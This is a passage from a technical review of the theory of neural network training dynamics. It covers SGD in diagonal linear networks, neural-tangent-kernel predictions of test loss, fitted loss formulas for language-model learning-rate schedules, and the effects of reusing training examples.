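A diagonal linear network gives each input its own pair of weights, u_i and v_i. The student's effective weight on input i is the product u_i v_i, or a difference of squares such as u_i² − v_i². The difference of squares can start at zero with u_i = v_i and then become positive or negative, whereas a product of two equal weights can never become negative.

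*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* covers online SGD on single examples with a learning rate that does not shrink to zero in the limit. The inputs are Gaussian. Suppose they are uncorrelated with variance 1/N and the teacher's weights are of order 1, so the excess loss L is the average of δ_i² over the inputs. With learning rate γ and time α = t/N, the product form follows

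du_i = −γv_i (δ_i dα + √L dB_i), dv_i = −γu_i (δ_i dα + √L dB_i),

where the B_i are independent Brownian motions. The pairs affect one another only through L. Averaging over the inputs gives

dL/dα = −2γ⟨sδ²⟩ + γ²L⟨s² + 2uvδ⟩.

When N is large, these averages are nearly deterministic, but the equation is still not closed because the average ⟨sδ²⟩ requires its own equation, which introduces further averages. The paper solves this with a partial differential equation for a function from which all the averages can be recovered. Simulating the stochastic equations takes less computation and is usually the better choice in practice.

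If every teacher weight is 1 and the student is close to u_i = v_i = 1, then s = 2 and dL/dα = −4γ(1 − γ)L. The loss shrinks if γ is below 1, which is half the limit for one layer.

The theorem assumes that the weights stay bounded and that the input covariance is diagonal. Up to any fixed α, the error then shrinks faster than N^(−ε) for any ε below ½. The paper also proves that the loss decays exponentially with high probability at small γ, so bounded weights need not be assumed, at least for uncorrelated inputs and a teacher whose weights are all 1. In simulations with correlated inputs, a modified stochastic equation still matched SGD. In some runs with large steps, the loss first rose sharply while the average curvature fell. Gradient flow cannot reproduce this because it never increases the loss.

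Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, instead apply mean-field theory to gradient flow on a fixed data set. With unlimited data and no weight decay, each effective weight w follows

dw/dt = −√(w² + u₀⁴) (w − w*),

where u₀ is the initial size of u and v. This case also describes online SGD at a very small learning rate. If u₀ is large, the square root stays close to u₀² and the network behaves like a single layer. If u₀ is small, each weight stays near zero until about t = 2 ln(1/u₀)/|w*|. For u₀ = 0.01, teacher weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become active at times of about 9, 18 and 92. A one-layer student with uncorrelated inputs would learn all three at the same relative speed.

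When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, many sets of weights fit the data. Nishiyama and Imaizumi show that a smaller initial size u₀ then leads to a solution closer to the sparsest one, which lowers the test error if the teacher is sparse but also slows convergence. With fresh examples and inputs that vary in every direction, only one set of effective weights has zero excess loss, so u₀ affects how fast the student learns but not the effective weights it ends up with.

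Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Quadratically Parameterized Linear Regression*, return to online SGD, with effective weights v_i², power-law inputs and noisy labels. The learning rate is constant at first and then halves at regular intervals. If b > a, the excess loss after T examples falls as

T^(−2(a−1)/(a+b)),

while a one-layer student with a good schedule achieves T^(−(a−1)/b). When a ≥ b, label noise limits both students to the exponent 1 − 1/a.

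The improvement comes from an effective learning rate that adapts to each direction. Once v_i² is close to the teacher's weight w*_i, direction i learns at a speed proportional to λ_i w*_i instead of λ_i. This product falls as k^(−(a+b)/2), so the network behaves like a one-layer student with (a + b)/2 in place of b. If b > a, the teacher's weights grow with k, and learning speeds up most for the weakest inputs.

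The table compares this with the result for ordinary two-layer networks, for the two pairs of exponents that Ding and colleagues simulated. The last column is for noiseless labels and a small learning rate.

| a, b | One layer | Diagonal network | Fully connected, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the first row, halving the loss takes 32, 16 and 8 times as many examples, respectively. Ding and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, but only for independent inputs. A diagonal network treats each input separately, so rotating the inputs changes what it can learn quickly, unlike in a fully connected network with random initial weights.

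### Correlated inputs in two fully connected layers

Correlated inputs also affect the order in which a fully connected network learns. In *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) study gradient flow in a two-layer network with one output and very small initial weights. The inputs have variance 1 + ρ along one direction, the spike, and variance 1 along all others.

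When the weights are near zero, the gradient points along Σw* rather than w*. The weights therefore grow first in a direction with too large a component along the spike, and only later turn toward the teacher. For unlimited data, Watanabe and colleagues reduce training to two coupled equations, one for the weights along Σw* and one for the weights along a perpendicular direction.

For example, let ρ = 20 and let the teacher have length 1 and a component of 0.3 along the spike. The initial direction Σw* makes an angle of 64 degrees with w*. The best fit along Σw* removes 71 per cent of the loss, and the second phase removes the rest. For initial weights of order 10⁻⁵, the first drop in the loss comes about 6.7 times sooner than it would with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. The second phase is slower because the inputs have a variance of only 1.4 along the remaining direction, compared with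 20.6 along Σw*.

The second phase disappears if the teacher is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the spike. Otherwise, a plateau followed by a sharp drop and a slow tail can occur even with one output and two distinct eigenvalues.

### Choosing between one layer and several

The one-layer formula is enough if the other layers are fixed, or if they change too little to affect the speed of learning. For the product uv, we can check this by tracking s, the sum of the squared weights. Under gradient flow, if a student starts at (10, 0) and learns a target of 1, s changes from 100 to 100.02, and the one-layer formula works well with ηs in place of η. If the student starts at (1, 0), s grows from 1 to 2.24, and if it starts at (0.1, 0.1), s grows from 0.02 to 2. The one-layer formula fails in both cases.

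The loss curve can also reveal changing features. At a small constant learning rate, the expected loss of a one-layer student is a sum of decaying exponentials with positive coefficients, plus a constant if the labels are noisy. The logarithm of such a sum never gets steeper over time. If the logarithm of a smoothed loss curve becomes clearly steeper during training, the features, the learning rate or the data must be changing.

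When depth does matter, the choice of theory depends on the architecture and on whether gradient noise is important.

| Work | Network | Training | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and Pehlevan | fully connected, any fixed depth | online SGD with large batches, or repeated data | loss curve, solved numerically |
| *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* | diagonal | online SGD on single examples | loss curve, solved numerically |
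| Ding and colleagues | diagonal | online SGD with a falling learning rate | slope of a power law |
| Corlouer and colleagues | fully connected, aligned layers | continuous-time model of SGD | one equation per direction |
| Nishiyama and Imaizumi | diagonal | gradient flow on fixed data | loss curve and time scales |
| Watanabe and colleagues | fully connected, two layers | gradient flow | two equations and their time scales |

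The gradient flow results give good estimates of how long a plateau lasts at a small learning rate. They cannot give a stability limit, the final error from noisy labels or how much small batches degrade training, all of which depend on gradient noise.

Solving the mean-field equations for T updates takes memory proportional to T² per layer and computing time proportional to T³. Training the network takes time proportional to H²mT per layer. The two computing times are equal, up to constant factors, at about T = H√m, or 11,000 updates when the width H and batch size m are both 500. For longer runs, it is faster to train the network a few times and average the curves.

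## Predicting the test loss of a trained nonlinear network

The one-layer formulas also predict the test loss of a nonlinear network if its weights change so little during training that its output stays nearly linear in them. The prediction needs only the network's gradients before training and a sample of labelled inputs. It has worked well for fixed random features and for the slope of the learning curve in wide networks. For language models, researchers keep the form of the linear formula but fit its constants to a real training run. Fitting the constants makes this a weaker test of the theory, but the fitted formula has helped researchers choose learning-rate schedules.

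### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the weights before training. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ψ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where ψ(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at θ₀. This is a linear student with features ψ(x), weights θ − θ₀ that start at zero, and target y − f(x; θ₀), so the earlier formulas apply.

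A network can have millions of weights, which makes the covariance matrix of ψ(x) too large to store. The neural tangent kernel avoids the problem:

K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′).

If the network makes an error e on x′, one update on x′ changes its output on x by −ηK(x, x′)e. The kernel measures how strongly training on one example affects the output on another. Its eigenvalues over a sample of inputs estimate the eigenvalues of the feature covariance.

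The linearisation holds as long as the kernel barely changes during training. A small network shows when this happens. Take H pairs of weights and the output f = (u₁v₁ + … + u_H v_H)x/√H. At x = 1, the kernel is the average of u_i² + v_i², which is about 2 if the initial weights have variance 1. Under gradient flow, K² − 4f²/H stays constant, so a network that starts with zero output and K = 2 has

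K = 2√(1 + f²/H)

by the time its output reaches f. Learning a target of 1 raises the kernel by 41 per cent for a single pair and by 0.5 per cent for 100 pairs. With 100 pairs and a target of 10, the increase is 41 per cent again. A wide network therefore stays close to linear only if the target is not too large. In the maximal-update parameterisation described in the previous section, the kernel changes at every width.

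One can also linearise around weights that training has already reached. In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) do this for networks trained on noisy labels, with a shared hidden layer and one output each for a main and an auxiliary task. For linear units, they derive a simple relation between the two final errors that also holds approximately for two kinds of nonlinear unit. The best weight for the auxiliary task is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for linear units and usually lower for nonlinear ones. The method assumes that the network is already near a solution, so it cannot predict how long training takes to get there.

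### Measuring the spectrum and the target

Bordelon and Pehlevan explain how to obtain the eigenvalues and task powers from data. For a sample of M inputs and a network with one output, the whole procedure is:

1. Compute the M × M matrix K of kernel values for all pairs of inputs.
2. Find the eigenvalues λ_k of K/M and the corresponding unit eigenvectors e_k.
3. Subtract the network's initial outputs from the labels to get a list r of M targets, and set p_k = (e_k·r)²/M.
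4. At each step, replace every p_k with [(1 − ηλ_k)² + η²λ_k²/m] p_k + (η²/m) λ_k² L_t, where L_t is the sum of the current p_k.
5. Compare L_t with the mean test loss of several real runs that use the same η and m.

Each p_k starts at λ_k v_k², the share of the loss along direction k, and step 4 is the earlier recursion multiplied by λ_k. In their appendix, Bordelon and Pehlevan use v_k for the square root of p_k, so putting those values into their main formula would count the eigenvalues twice. For a network with several outputs that share the same kernel, one can sum the p_k over the outputs.

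A small example has two inputs with kernel values K(x, x) = K(x′, x′) = 2 and K(x, x′) = 1, and targets of 3 and 1. The eigenvalues of K/2 are 1.5 and 0.5, and their shares of the loss are 4 and 1, which add up to the mean squared target of 5. For η = 0.2 and m = 1, the recursion gives an expected loss of 3.64 after one example, while the true average over the two possible examples is 2.90. The recursion assumes Gaussian features, which is a poor approximation for only two inputs.

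The sample size limits how far into training the formula can predict the loss. A sample of 10,000 images gives a kernel matrix with 100 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle, but it provides at most 10,000 eigenvalues, and the smallest are unreliable. The prediction should therefore stop well before the student starts to learn the corresponding directions.

Label noise needs separate treatment because, when the kernel matrix has full rank, some set of weights fits every label in the sample, including the noise. Noise of variance σ² adds about σ²/M to each p_k, so it appears as a flat floor at high ranks. For M = 10,000, a floor of 0.00001 implies σ² = 0.1. The correction is to subtract the floor from every p_k and add σ² to L_t in step 4 as ordinary label noise.

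### Random features and wide networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan first tested the theory on fixed features. They passed images through 4,000 random ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. They trained only the weights applied to these 4,000 outputs. The student's task was to distinguish 8s from 9s in MNIST, or the last two classes of CIFAR-10.

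The predicted loss curves closely followed the average of repeated runs for different learning rates, batch sizes and levels of label noise, with no constants fitted to the loss. Learning was much slower on unstructured random vectors passed through the same kind of units, as expected from their measured spectrum. This student is exactly linear in its trainable weights, so the experiment tested the Gaussian approximation but not the linearisation.

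A second experiment tested both. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained fully connected ReLU networks of several depths, each with 500 units per layer, on all ten MNIST digits. They computed the kernel that such networks would have at infinite width, using 10,000 random images (6,000 according to their appendix), and fitted one power law to its eigenvalues and another to the p_k. They used the two exponents to predict the slope of the test loss, (a − 1)/b, which matched the trained networks well.

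Deeper networks had a similar a but a smaller b. Their eigenvalues fell more slowly with rank, which makes the weaker directions faster to learn. For example, if a = 1.5 and b falls from 1.5 to 1.25, the exponent of the loss rises from 0.33 to 0.40, and halving the loss takes 5.7 times as many examples instead of 8 times as many. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a steeper predicted slope than a fully connected one because its a was larger, meaning that more of its target lay in high-variance directions.

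This second test was less strict than the first because it checked only the predicted slope of the curve. The exponents came from the one-pass theory, but the networks reused images from a finite set. The agreement suggests that this reuse had little effect on the slope over the range shown, but it does not test the correction for repeated data.

### Learning-rate schedules for language models

Nobody has predicted a large language model's loss by measuring its kernel in this way. Instead, researchers have fitted the linear formula to one training run and used it to predict runs with other learning-rate schedules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived the formula for a linear student with power-law data. Progress depends on the intrinsic time T, the sum of all learning rates so far, and the loss is approximately

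L(T) = L_∞ + A T^(−s) + ∫₀^T κ(T − u) n(u) η(u)/m(u) du.

As in the Volterra equation, the integral is the accumulated gradient noise. The term before it is the part of the target that the student has not yet learned, where s = (a − 1)/b. The noise added at time u is proportional to η/m and to n(u), which combines label noise with the error at that time. The memory kernel κ decays as a power law with exponent q = 2 − 1/b.

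A high learning rate makes T grow faster but adds more noise, which then decays slowly. Suppose q = 1, κ(T) = 1/(1 + T), and n and m are constant. The run holds η constant until T = 1,000 and then cuts it to a tenth. By the time the second phase is a tenth as long as the first, measured in steps, the noise part of the loss has fallen by 31 per cent. When the two phases are equally long, it has fallen by 59 per cent. The formula thus favours a long phase at a high rate followed by a short decay, like the best schedule for a < b described earlier. Practitioners call this pattern warmup-stable-decay (WSD).

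Li and colleagues trained language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. In one run of each model, they used the "8-1-1" schedule, which divides the learning rate by √10 after 80 per cent of training and again after 90 per cent. They fitted seven constants to the loss curve of that run. Without refitting, the formula closely predicted the loss curves for a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule and a cosine schedule.

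They also used a fitted formula to search for the best schedule for a different kind of model, a 1-billion-parameter mixture of experts. The schedule they found resembled WSD, but its final learning rate was far below the usual tenth of the peak. Training the model with it gave a lower final loss than any of the three standard schedules. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit, because they used it to find a schedule that nobody had yet tried on the model.

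Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, derived an exact recursion for fixed random features when the learning rate η and batch size m both vary. Without fitting any constants, the theory predicts that two runs with the same ratio m/η at each intrinsic time T should have nearly the same loss at equal T, even if one run changes the batch size and the other the learning rate. This prediction held for language models with up to 300 million parameters trained with plain SGD. With the Muon optimiser, the curves matched only when the runs shared m/η² instead, so the linear formula for SGD does not apply to Muon without modification.

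Wang and colleagues also fitted a version of the formula to runs with the 8-1-1 schedule and used it to predict WSD runs without refitting. Fits on three text data sets gave memory exponents q of 1.02, 0.95 and 1.00. In the linear model, q = 1 corresponds to eigenvalues that fall as 1/k, but the fit does not show that the network has such a spectrum. They also prove that the loss can follow a power law even when the eigenvalues do not. For example, if λ_k falls as e^(−k) and p_k as e^(−k/2), the unlearned part of the target falls roughly as T^(−1/2).

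The most detailed error figures come from *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They fitted two versions of the formula to four runs of a 124-million-parameter model and used them to predict six others. One version used the nominal learning rate, and the other used the *effective* learning rate, which is the nominal rate divided by the norm of the weight matrix. They differ because a step of a given size changes the direction of a matrix with a large norm less than that of a matrix with a small one.

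| Runs | Root-mean-square error, nominal rate | The same, effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| four used for the fit | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| four with other schedules | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| two with Hyperball | 0.251 | 0.021 |

Changing only the random seed shifted the loss by an average of 0.011 to 0.016. With the effective rate, the errors for new schedules are therefore about as small as the differences between repeated runs.

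The twelvefold improvement in the last row is less impressive than it looks because Hyperball holds each weight matrix at a fixed norm and rescales every update, so its nominal learning rate is in different units from the others. The row for other schedules is a fairer comparison, and it shows the error falling by a little under half. The effective rate also depends on weight norms recorded during the run being predicted, so forecasting a run before it starts would require predicting those norms too.

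These experiments differ in how much of the result was open when the prediction was made.

| Test | Taken from data or earlier runs | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and Pehlevan, random features | measured spectrum and target | whole loss curve |
| Bordelon and Pehlevan, width 500 | two exponents fitted to the kernel | slope of the loss |
| Li and colleagues, up to 1 billion parameters | seven constants fitted to one loss curve | curves for other schedules, and a better schedule |
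| Wang and colleagues, up to 300 million parameters | constants fitted to a loss curve | curves for other schedules |
| Liu and colleagues, 124 million parameters | constants fitted to four loss curves, and weight norms from each predicted run | six other loss curves |

Only the methods in the first two rows start from the network and the data. In the others, the fitted constants can absorb the effects of features that change during training, an adaptive optimiser or a loss other than squared error. Such a fit can transfer to another schedule for the same model and data, but it gives no reason to expect the same constants for a new architecture or data set.

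### Signs that the features are changing

A real network's loss may fall faster than the measured spectrum predicts because the network is learning better features, because its features are not Gaussian, or because the spectrum was poorly measured. To separate these causes, one can train the linearised network on the same examples, keeping ψ(x) fixed. If its loss follows the formula while the full network's loss falls faster, the difference comes from changes that the linearisation leaves out. If both losses depart from the formula in the same way, the measurement or the Gaussian assumption is wrong.

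A long plateau followed by a sudden drop is clearer evidence, because a one-layer student's expected loss cannot take this shape at a small constant learning rate. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) analysed such a plateau in networks whose hidden units square their weighted sums.

The simplest case is the phase retrieval problem described earlier, with one hidden unit in each network, uncorrelated inputs and weight vectors that start with equal length. Let ρ be the overlap between the vectors and Q the student's squared length, both scaled so that a perfect student has ρ = Q = 1. The expected loss is

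L = 3 − 2Q + 3Q² − 4ρ².

With 10,000 inputs, ρ starts at about 0.01, so the student can at first reduce its loss only by changing its length. Q shrinks from 1 to 1/3, which lowers the loss from 4 to 2.67. On the plateau, ρ grows exponentially, but the loss depends on ρ², so it falls by only 1.5 per cent as ρ rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The loss drops quickly once ρ is large enough to affect it noticeably.

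The table gives a numerical solution of the small-learning-rate equations. The number of examples is calculated for η = 0.01 in the convention of Bocchi and colleagues, which corresponds to γ = 0.02 in the convention used here.

| Examples | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 |
| 400,000 | 2.6 |
| 600,000 | 1.5 |
| 800,000 | 0.1 |

A student with fixed features could learn the same target from all the products of two inputs. There are about 50 million of these, so by the isotropic formula the loss would take roughly 50 million examples to fall by a factor of e. The network whose weights can turn toward the teacher's has almost finished learning after fewer than a million examples, although its loss barely changes for hundreds of thousands of them.

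For a student with p hidden units and a teacher with p*, Bocchi and colleagues find that the overlaps initially grow at a rate of 8/(pp*), with time measured as the learning rate times the number of examples per input. Each hidden unit aligns with the teacher independently at this stage, so the unit that starts with the largest overlap mostly determines when the plateau ends. Extra units make a large initial overlap more likely but shorten the plateau only modestly. In simulations with 10,000 inputs, six student units and three teacher units, the overlaps and the loss closely followed the theory.

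The most direct way to check whether the one-layer formula still applies is to recompute the kernel during training. If the kernel has only been multiplied by a constant, the formula works with a different effective learning rate, but if its eigenvectors have rotated, no single learning rate can correct the prediction.

A general measure of similarity between two kernels can be high even when the network's learning speed on the target has changed substantially. In the earlier two-input example, suppose the targets are 1 and −1, so the whole target lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5. If training changes the kernel to K(x, x) = 3 for each input and 0 between them, the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is 0.89. But the eigenvalue along the target has tripled to 1.5, so the network learns it three times as fast. Recomputing the λ_k and p_k from the new kernel and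 the current errors is therefore better than relying on a similarity measure.

Features can also get worse. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies very wide two-layer networks that learn a nonlinear function of one direction in the input by one-pass SGD with large batches. Let R be the alignment of the first-layer weights with that direction and a the size of the second-layer weights. At R = 0, a does not change and R grows at a rate proportional to a, so the features change first. The second layer then adjusts much more slowly, and the test loss can fall in steps.

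In some cases, this slow adjustment moves R back toward zero, and the network loses the feature it had learned. Imai and colleagues attribute this unlearning to a strong nonlinear part in the target and find that larger initial second-layer weights make it less likely. A kernel measured halfway through training could therefore be out of date by the end, even if the loss changes slowly.

### A baseline or the wrong model

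Some researchers use the linear theory as a baseline. It predicts the loss a network would have if its features stayed fixed, so the difference between that prediction and the real loss measures how much the changing features helped. The random-feature results support this use because they show that the formula can be accurate when its assumptions hold. The experiments with networks of different depths also support it, because much of the difference in learning speed was already visible in the networks' kernels before training.

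The opposing view is that the theory leaves out feature learning, the main reason neural networks work well. The quadratic network is good evidence for this, because learning features cut the number of examples it needed by a factor of more than 50, and the linear curve has no plateau. A baseline this inaccurate is little help in understanding how the network learned. Bordelon and Pehlevan themselves describe their theory as accurate for lazy training and leave networks that learn features to future work.

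The language-model results do not settle the dispute. Intrinsic time and slowly fading gradient noise describe the loss well under different schedules, even though the models' features were free to change during training. Wang and colleagues argue that the linear model is useful if quantities derived from it, such as m/η, also predict the behaviour of larger networks, even if the two kinds of model differ in other respects. This supports using the formula to choose a schedule for a given model and data set, but not using a kernel measured before training to estimate how many examples a network will need for a task that depends on learning new features. The results also concern only the loss, and Liu and colleagues warn that two models with matching loss curves can still differ in their internal representations and in how well they perform other tasks.

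## Repeated and model-generated training data

The one-pass formula requires each example to be independent of the student's current weights. Repeating examples breaks this independence, so the recursion needs a different average. Labels from another model preserve independence if the inputs are fresh, but they change the weights the student converges to.

### Using an example twice

After an update on an example x, the weights depend on x, so averaging over x with the weights held fixed is no longer valid when x is used again.

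For a linear network with 100 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, noiseless labels and a learning rate of η = 0.005, the first example lowers the expected loss by 0.75 per cent. A fresh second example would lower it by another 0.74 per cent of the starting loss, but reusing the first one immediately would lower it by only 0.19 per cent. At η = 0.01, the second use has almost no effect because the first update already removed most of the error on that example.

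With noisy labels, the student also starts to fit the noise in each stored label. From the second pass on, the errors logged before each update therefore no longer measure the test error. A gap between them and the errors on held-out data shows that reusing examples has begun to have an effect.

### The recursion for a fixed training set

Bordelon and Pehlevan restore independence by holding the training set fixed. If each update draws its m examples at random, with replacement, from M stored examples, every draw is independent of the weights *given the set*. The earlier derivation then works with averages over the stored examples. Let Σ̂ be the average of x xᵀ over the set. For a noiseless teacher,

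C_{t+1} = (I − ηΣ̂) C_t (I − ηΣ̂) + (η²/m) [F_t − Σ̂C_tΣ̂],

where F_t is the average of x xᵀ C_t x xᵀ over the set. In F_t, each stored example counts in proportion to the student's expected squared error on it. The training loss is Tr(Σ̂C_t) and the test loss is Tr(ΣC_t), so the recursion uses the empirical covariance and the test uses the true one. The two matrices usually have different eigenvectors, so the off-diagonal errors, which dropped out of the one-pass formula, now affect the test loss.

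The student's weights can move only along directions that the stored inputs span. In the first example of this reference, the teacher's weights were (1, 2), the input variances were 4 and 1, and the first input was (1, −1). If the student trains repeatedly on this one example, its weights converge to (−0.5, 0.5). Its training error falls to zero, but its test loss rises from 8 to 11.25.

With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and M < N, the average test loss of a noiseless student that starts at zero never falls below a fraction 1 − M/N of its initial value. Bordelon and Pehlevan observed the same pattern with random nonlinear features of MNIST. The training error approached zero, while the test error levelled off at a value that depended on M. A Gaussian approximation to F_t predicted both curves.

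### Exact curves for many inputs

In the 1990s, Sollich and Barber, in *Online learning from finite training sets*, had already solved the case of uncorrelated inputs as N and M go to infinity together. (They use "online" for single-example updates even when examples repeat.) As with correlated inputs, the order parameters no longer form a closed system, because their equations involve terms with ever higher powers of the covariance, here Σ̂. Sollich and Barber instead follow the function w·exp(hΣ̂)w*, whose derivatives with respect to h supply all these terms at once. For large M/N and no weight decay, the final excess loss is approximately

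L_∞ ≈ σ² [N/M + γ/(2 − γ)], with γ = ηN.

The second term is the one-pass result, and the first is the extra error from having only M examples. For M = 10N and γ = 0.01, the one-pass formula gives 0.005σ², while the finite set adds about 0.1σ². The one-pass formula therefore greatly underestimates the final error at low learning rates, where the one-pass term is small.

With M < N and no weight decay, the final error doesn't depend on the learning rate, because the student eventually fits every label and stops updating. Large steps therefore do little harm when data are scarce. Simulations with only 50 inputs agreed with the theory. Sollich and Barber later extended the method in *Online learning from finite training sets in nonlinear networks*, but for nonlinear networks it is exact only when the training set is infinite.

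Paquette and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on multi-pass SGD, cover correlated inputs. Write L̂ for the mean squared training error and Ĝ and G for the training error and excess test loss under gradient flow on the same set. In the notation used here, without weight decay,

L̂(α) = Ĝ(α) + ∫₀^α K̂(α − s) L̂(s) ds,

L(α) = G(α) + ∫₀^α K(α − s) L̂(s) ds.

K̂(u) is γ²/N times Tr(Σ̂² exp(−2γΣ̂u)), and K(u) has ΣΣ̂ in place of Σ̂². The first equation determines the training error, which sets the size of the gradient noise in the second.

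Since K is never negative, gradient noise can only raise the test loss above that of gradient flow. If gradient flow overfits, so does SGD. This rules out, at least for linear students, the popular explanation that SGD generalises well because of its noise. The noise has no lasting effect on the test loss if the training error reaches zero, and otherwise its effect vanishes when the learning rate decays slowly enough.

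For uncorrelated inputs and M > N, the equations give

L_∞ = σ² [N/(M − N) + (1 − N/M) γ/(2 − γ)].

With M = 2N and γ = 1, gradient noise raises the final loss by 50 per cent. Sollich and Barber obtained the same figure by a different method.

### One pass or many

Collins-Woodfin and Paquette compared one-pass and many-pass training on a regression problem with 2,000 inputs. For small data sets, many passes gave a much lower test loss than one pass. For large sets, the results were close, and many passes were slightly worse.

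The formulas above reproduce this pattern. The table is for uncorrelated inputs, a starting loss of 1, label noise with variance 0.04 and γ = 1.

| Examples M | Excess loss after one pass | Excess loss after very many passes |
|---|---|---|
| N/2 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| N | 0.39 | grows without limit |
| 2N | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 5N | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| 10N | 0.0400 | 0.0404 |

At M = 10N, one pass already reduces the error to the minimum set by gradient noise, so further passes only add error from fitting a finite sample. At M = N, the stored inputs barely vary along some directions, and fitting the noisy labels there requires very large weights. Early stopping and weight decay both keep the weights from growing that large.

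The comparison also depends on how the examples are drawn. Drawing M times with replacement uses only about 63 per cent of the set. Shuffling uses every example once, so its first pass is exactly online SGD. Collins–Woodfin and Paquette note that researchers generally expect shuffling to be faster, but the fixed-set theories here assume replacement. Their one-pass theorem does not apply directly to the stored set. The input's component along a stored example is usually of order 1 but jumps to about √N when that example is drawn, which violates the theorem's tail condition.

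For power-law inputs with noisy labels, repetition can make the learning curve steeper. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) derives the slope from the exponents used earlier, a for the target and b for the eigenvalues. If b > a and the model is large enough, the excess loss falls as M^(−(a−1)/b) after one pass and as M^(−(a−1)/a) after about M^(b/a−1) passes, up to logarithmic factors. For a = 1.5 and b = 2.5, halving the excess loss takes 32 times as many examples with one pass but 8 times as many with repetition. Repetition then requires about 100 passes over 1,000 examples, or 460 over 10,000. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) likewise finds that the value of K passes depends on the size of the dataset as well as on K, a dependence on size that an earlier empirical scaling law left out.

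### Single examples or the full gradient

When the training set is fixed, a student can also compute the exact gradient of the training loss before each update, which is called offline, or full-batch, training. Sollich and Barber found that single-example updates reach almost the same test error as full-batch training in the same number of passes if each method uses its best learning rate.

*Online Learning from Finite Training Sets and Robustness to Input Bias* (1998) reports that single-example updates do better than full-batch updates when the inputs have a non-zero mean. For 100 input components, each with mean 0.5 and variance 1, the mean raises the largest eigenvalue of ⟨x xᵀ⟩ from 1 to 26, which cuts the largest stable learning rate for full-batch updates from 2 to 0.08. The largest stable rate for single-example updates depends mostly on the trace, which rises only from 100 to 125.

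Paquette and colleagues find that SGD needs roughly Tr Σ̂ / (M√(λ_max λ_min)) times as many passes as the best full-batch method that uses momentum, where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of Σ̂. For uncorrelated inputs and M > N this ratio equals N/(M − N), so SGD needs about five times as many passes when M = 1.2N and a ninth as many when M = 10N. The image data sets they measured tended to favour SGD.

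### The deep bootstrap and later results

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, asked whether online training could explain generalisation in ordinary deep learning. They split the test error of a network trained on a fixed set into the test error of the same network trained for as many steps on fresh data, plus the difference between the two errors, which they called the bootstrap error. If the bootstrap error is small, a network that learns quickly from fresh data should also generalise well from a fixed set.

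Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 synthetic images for 100 passes, and again on 5 million images for one pass. They measured error as one minus the probability assigned to the correct class, and stopped each comparison once the training error of the repeated-data network fell to 1 per cent. The final test errors of the two training methods were very close for standard architectures, and often within 3 percentage points of each other for 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks.

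The gap is large for some problems. A linear student trained on N/2 noiseless examples with uncorrelated inputs never gets below half of its starting loss, while a student trained on fresh examples at γ = 1 reaches 0.7 per cent of its starting loss after 5N updates. For linear students, Paquette and colleagues derived an exact formula for the bootstrap error, which is the difference between the solutions of the multi-pass and one-pass Volterra equations. The formula predicts when the two curves separate, which was only observed in the original work.

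*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) extends the exact theory to students and teachers that apply nonlinear functions to a few weighted sums of the inputs. Its equations include a random jump each time a given example is drawn. In the linear case, only the mean and variance of these jumps matter, so a diffusion gives the same result and the theory reduces to that of Paquette and colleagues. The theory also reduces to gradient flow at small learning rates, and to the one-pass equations when M is much larger than N. Outside these cases, SGD can converge to solutions whose test error differs from that of both gradient flow and the diffusion.

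Repeating examples can also make a nonlinear target easier to find. When an example is used a second time, the student's error already depends on its label through the first update, so the gradient contains nonlinear functions of that label. Learning from a random start with a number of examples proportional to N then depends on the *generative exponent*, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce.

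Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found that training repeatedly on a smaller set of examples can reduce the computation needed. In one task, a two-layer network had to learn the product of six unknown inputs out of twenty, each ±1. With full-batch training, it needed 1,500 steps on 16,384 examples but more than 2,000 on all 1,048,576 possible examples. Each step on the smaller set also processed 64 times fewer examples, so the total computation was at least 85 times lower.

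Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to chance correlations in the small set, which make the second layer grow sooner. A larger second layer then speeds up learning in the first, as in the product of two weights discussed earlier. Training briefly on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, which is strong evidence for this explanation because random labels contain no information about the task. Adjusting the initial size or learning rate of each layer also removed much of the difference. A one-layer linear student has no second layer, so it cannot gain in this way. For some tasks, the network also had to move to a larger set later to generalise.

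### Mixing real and synthetic labels

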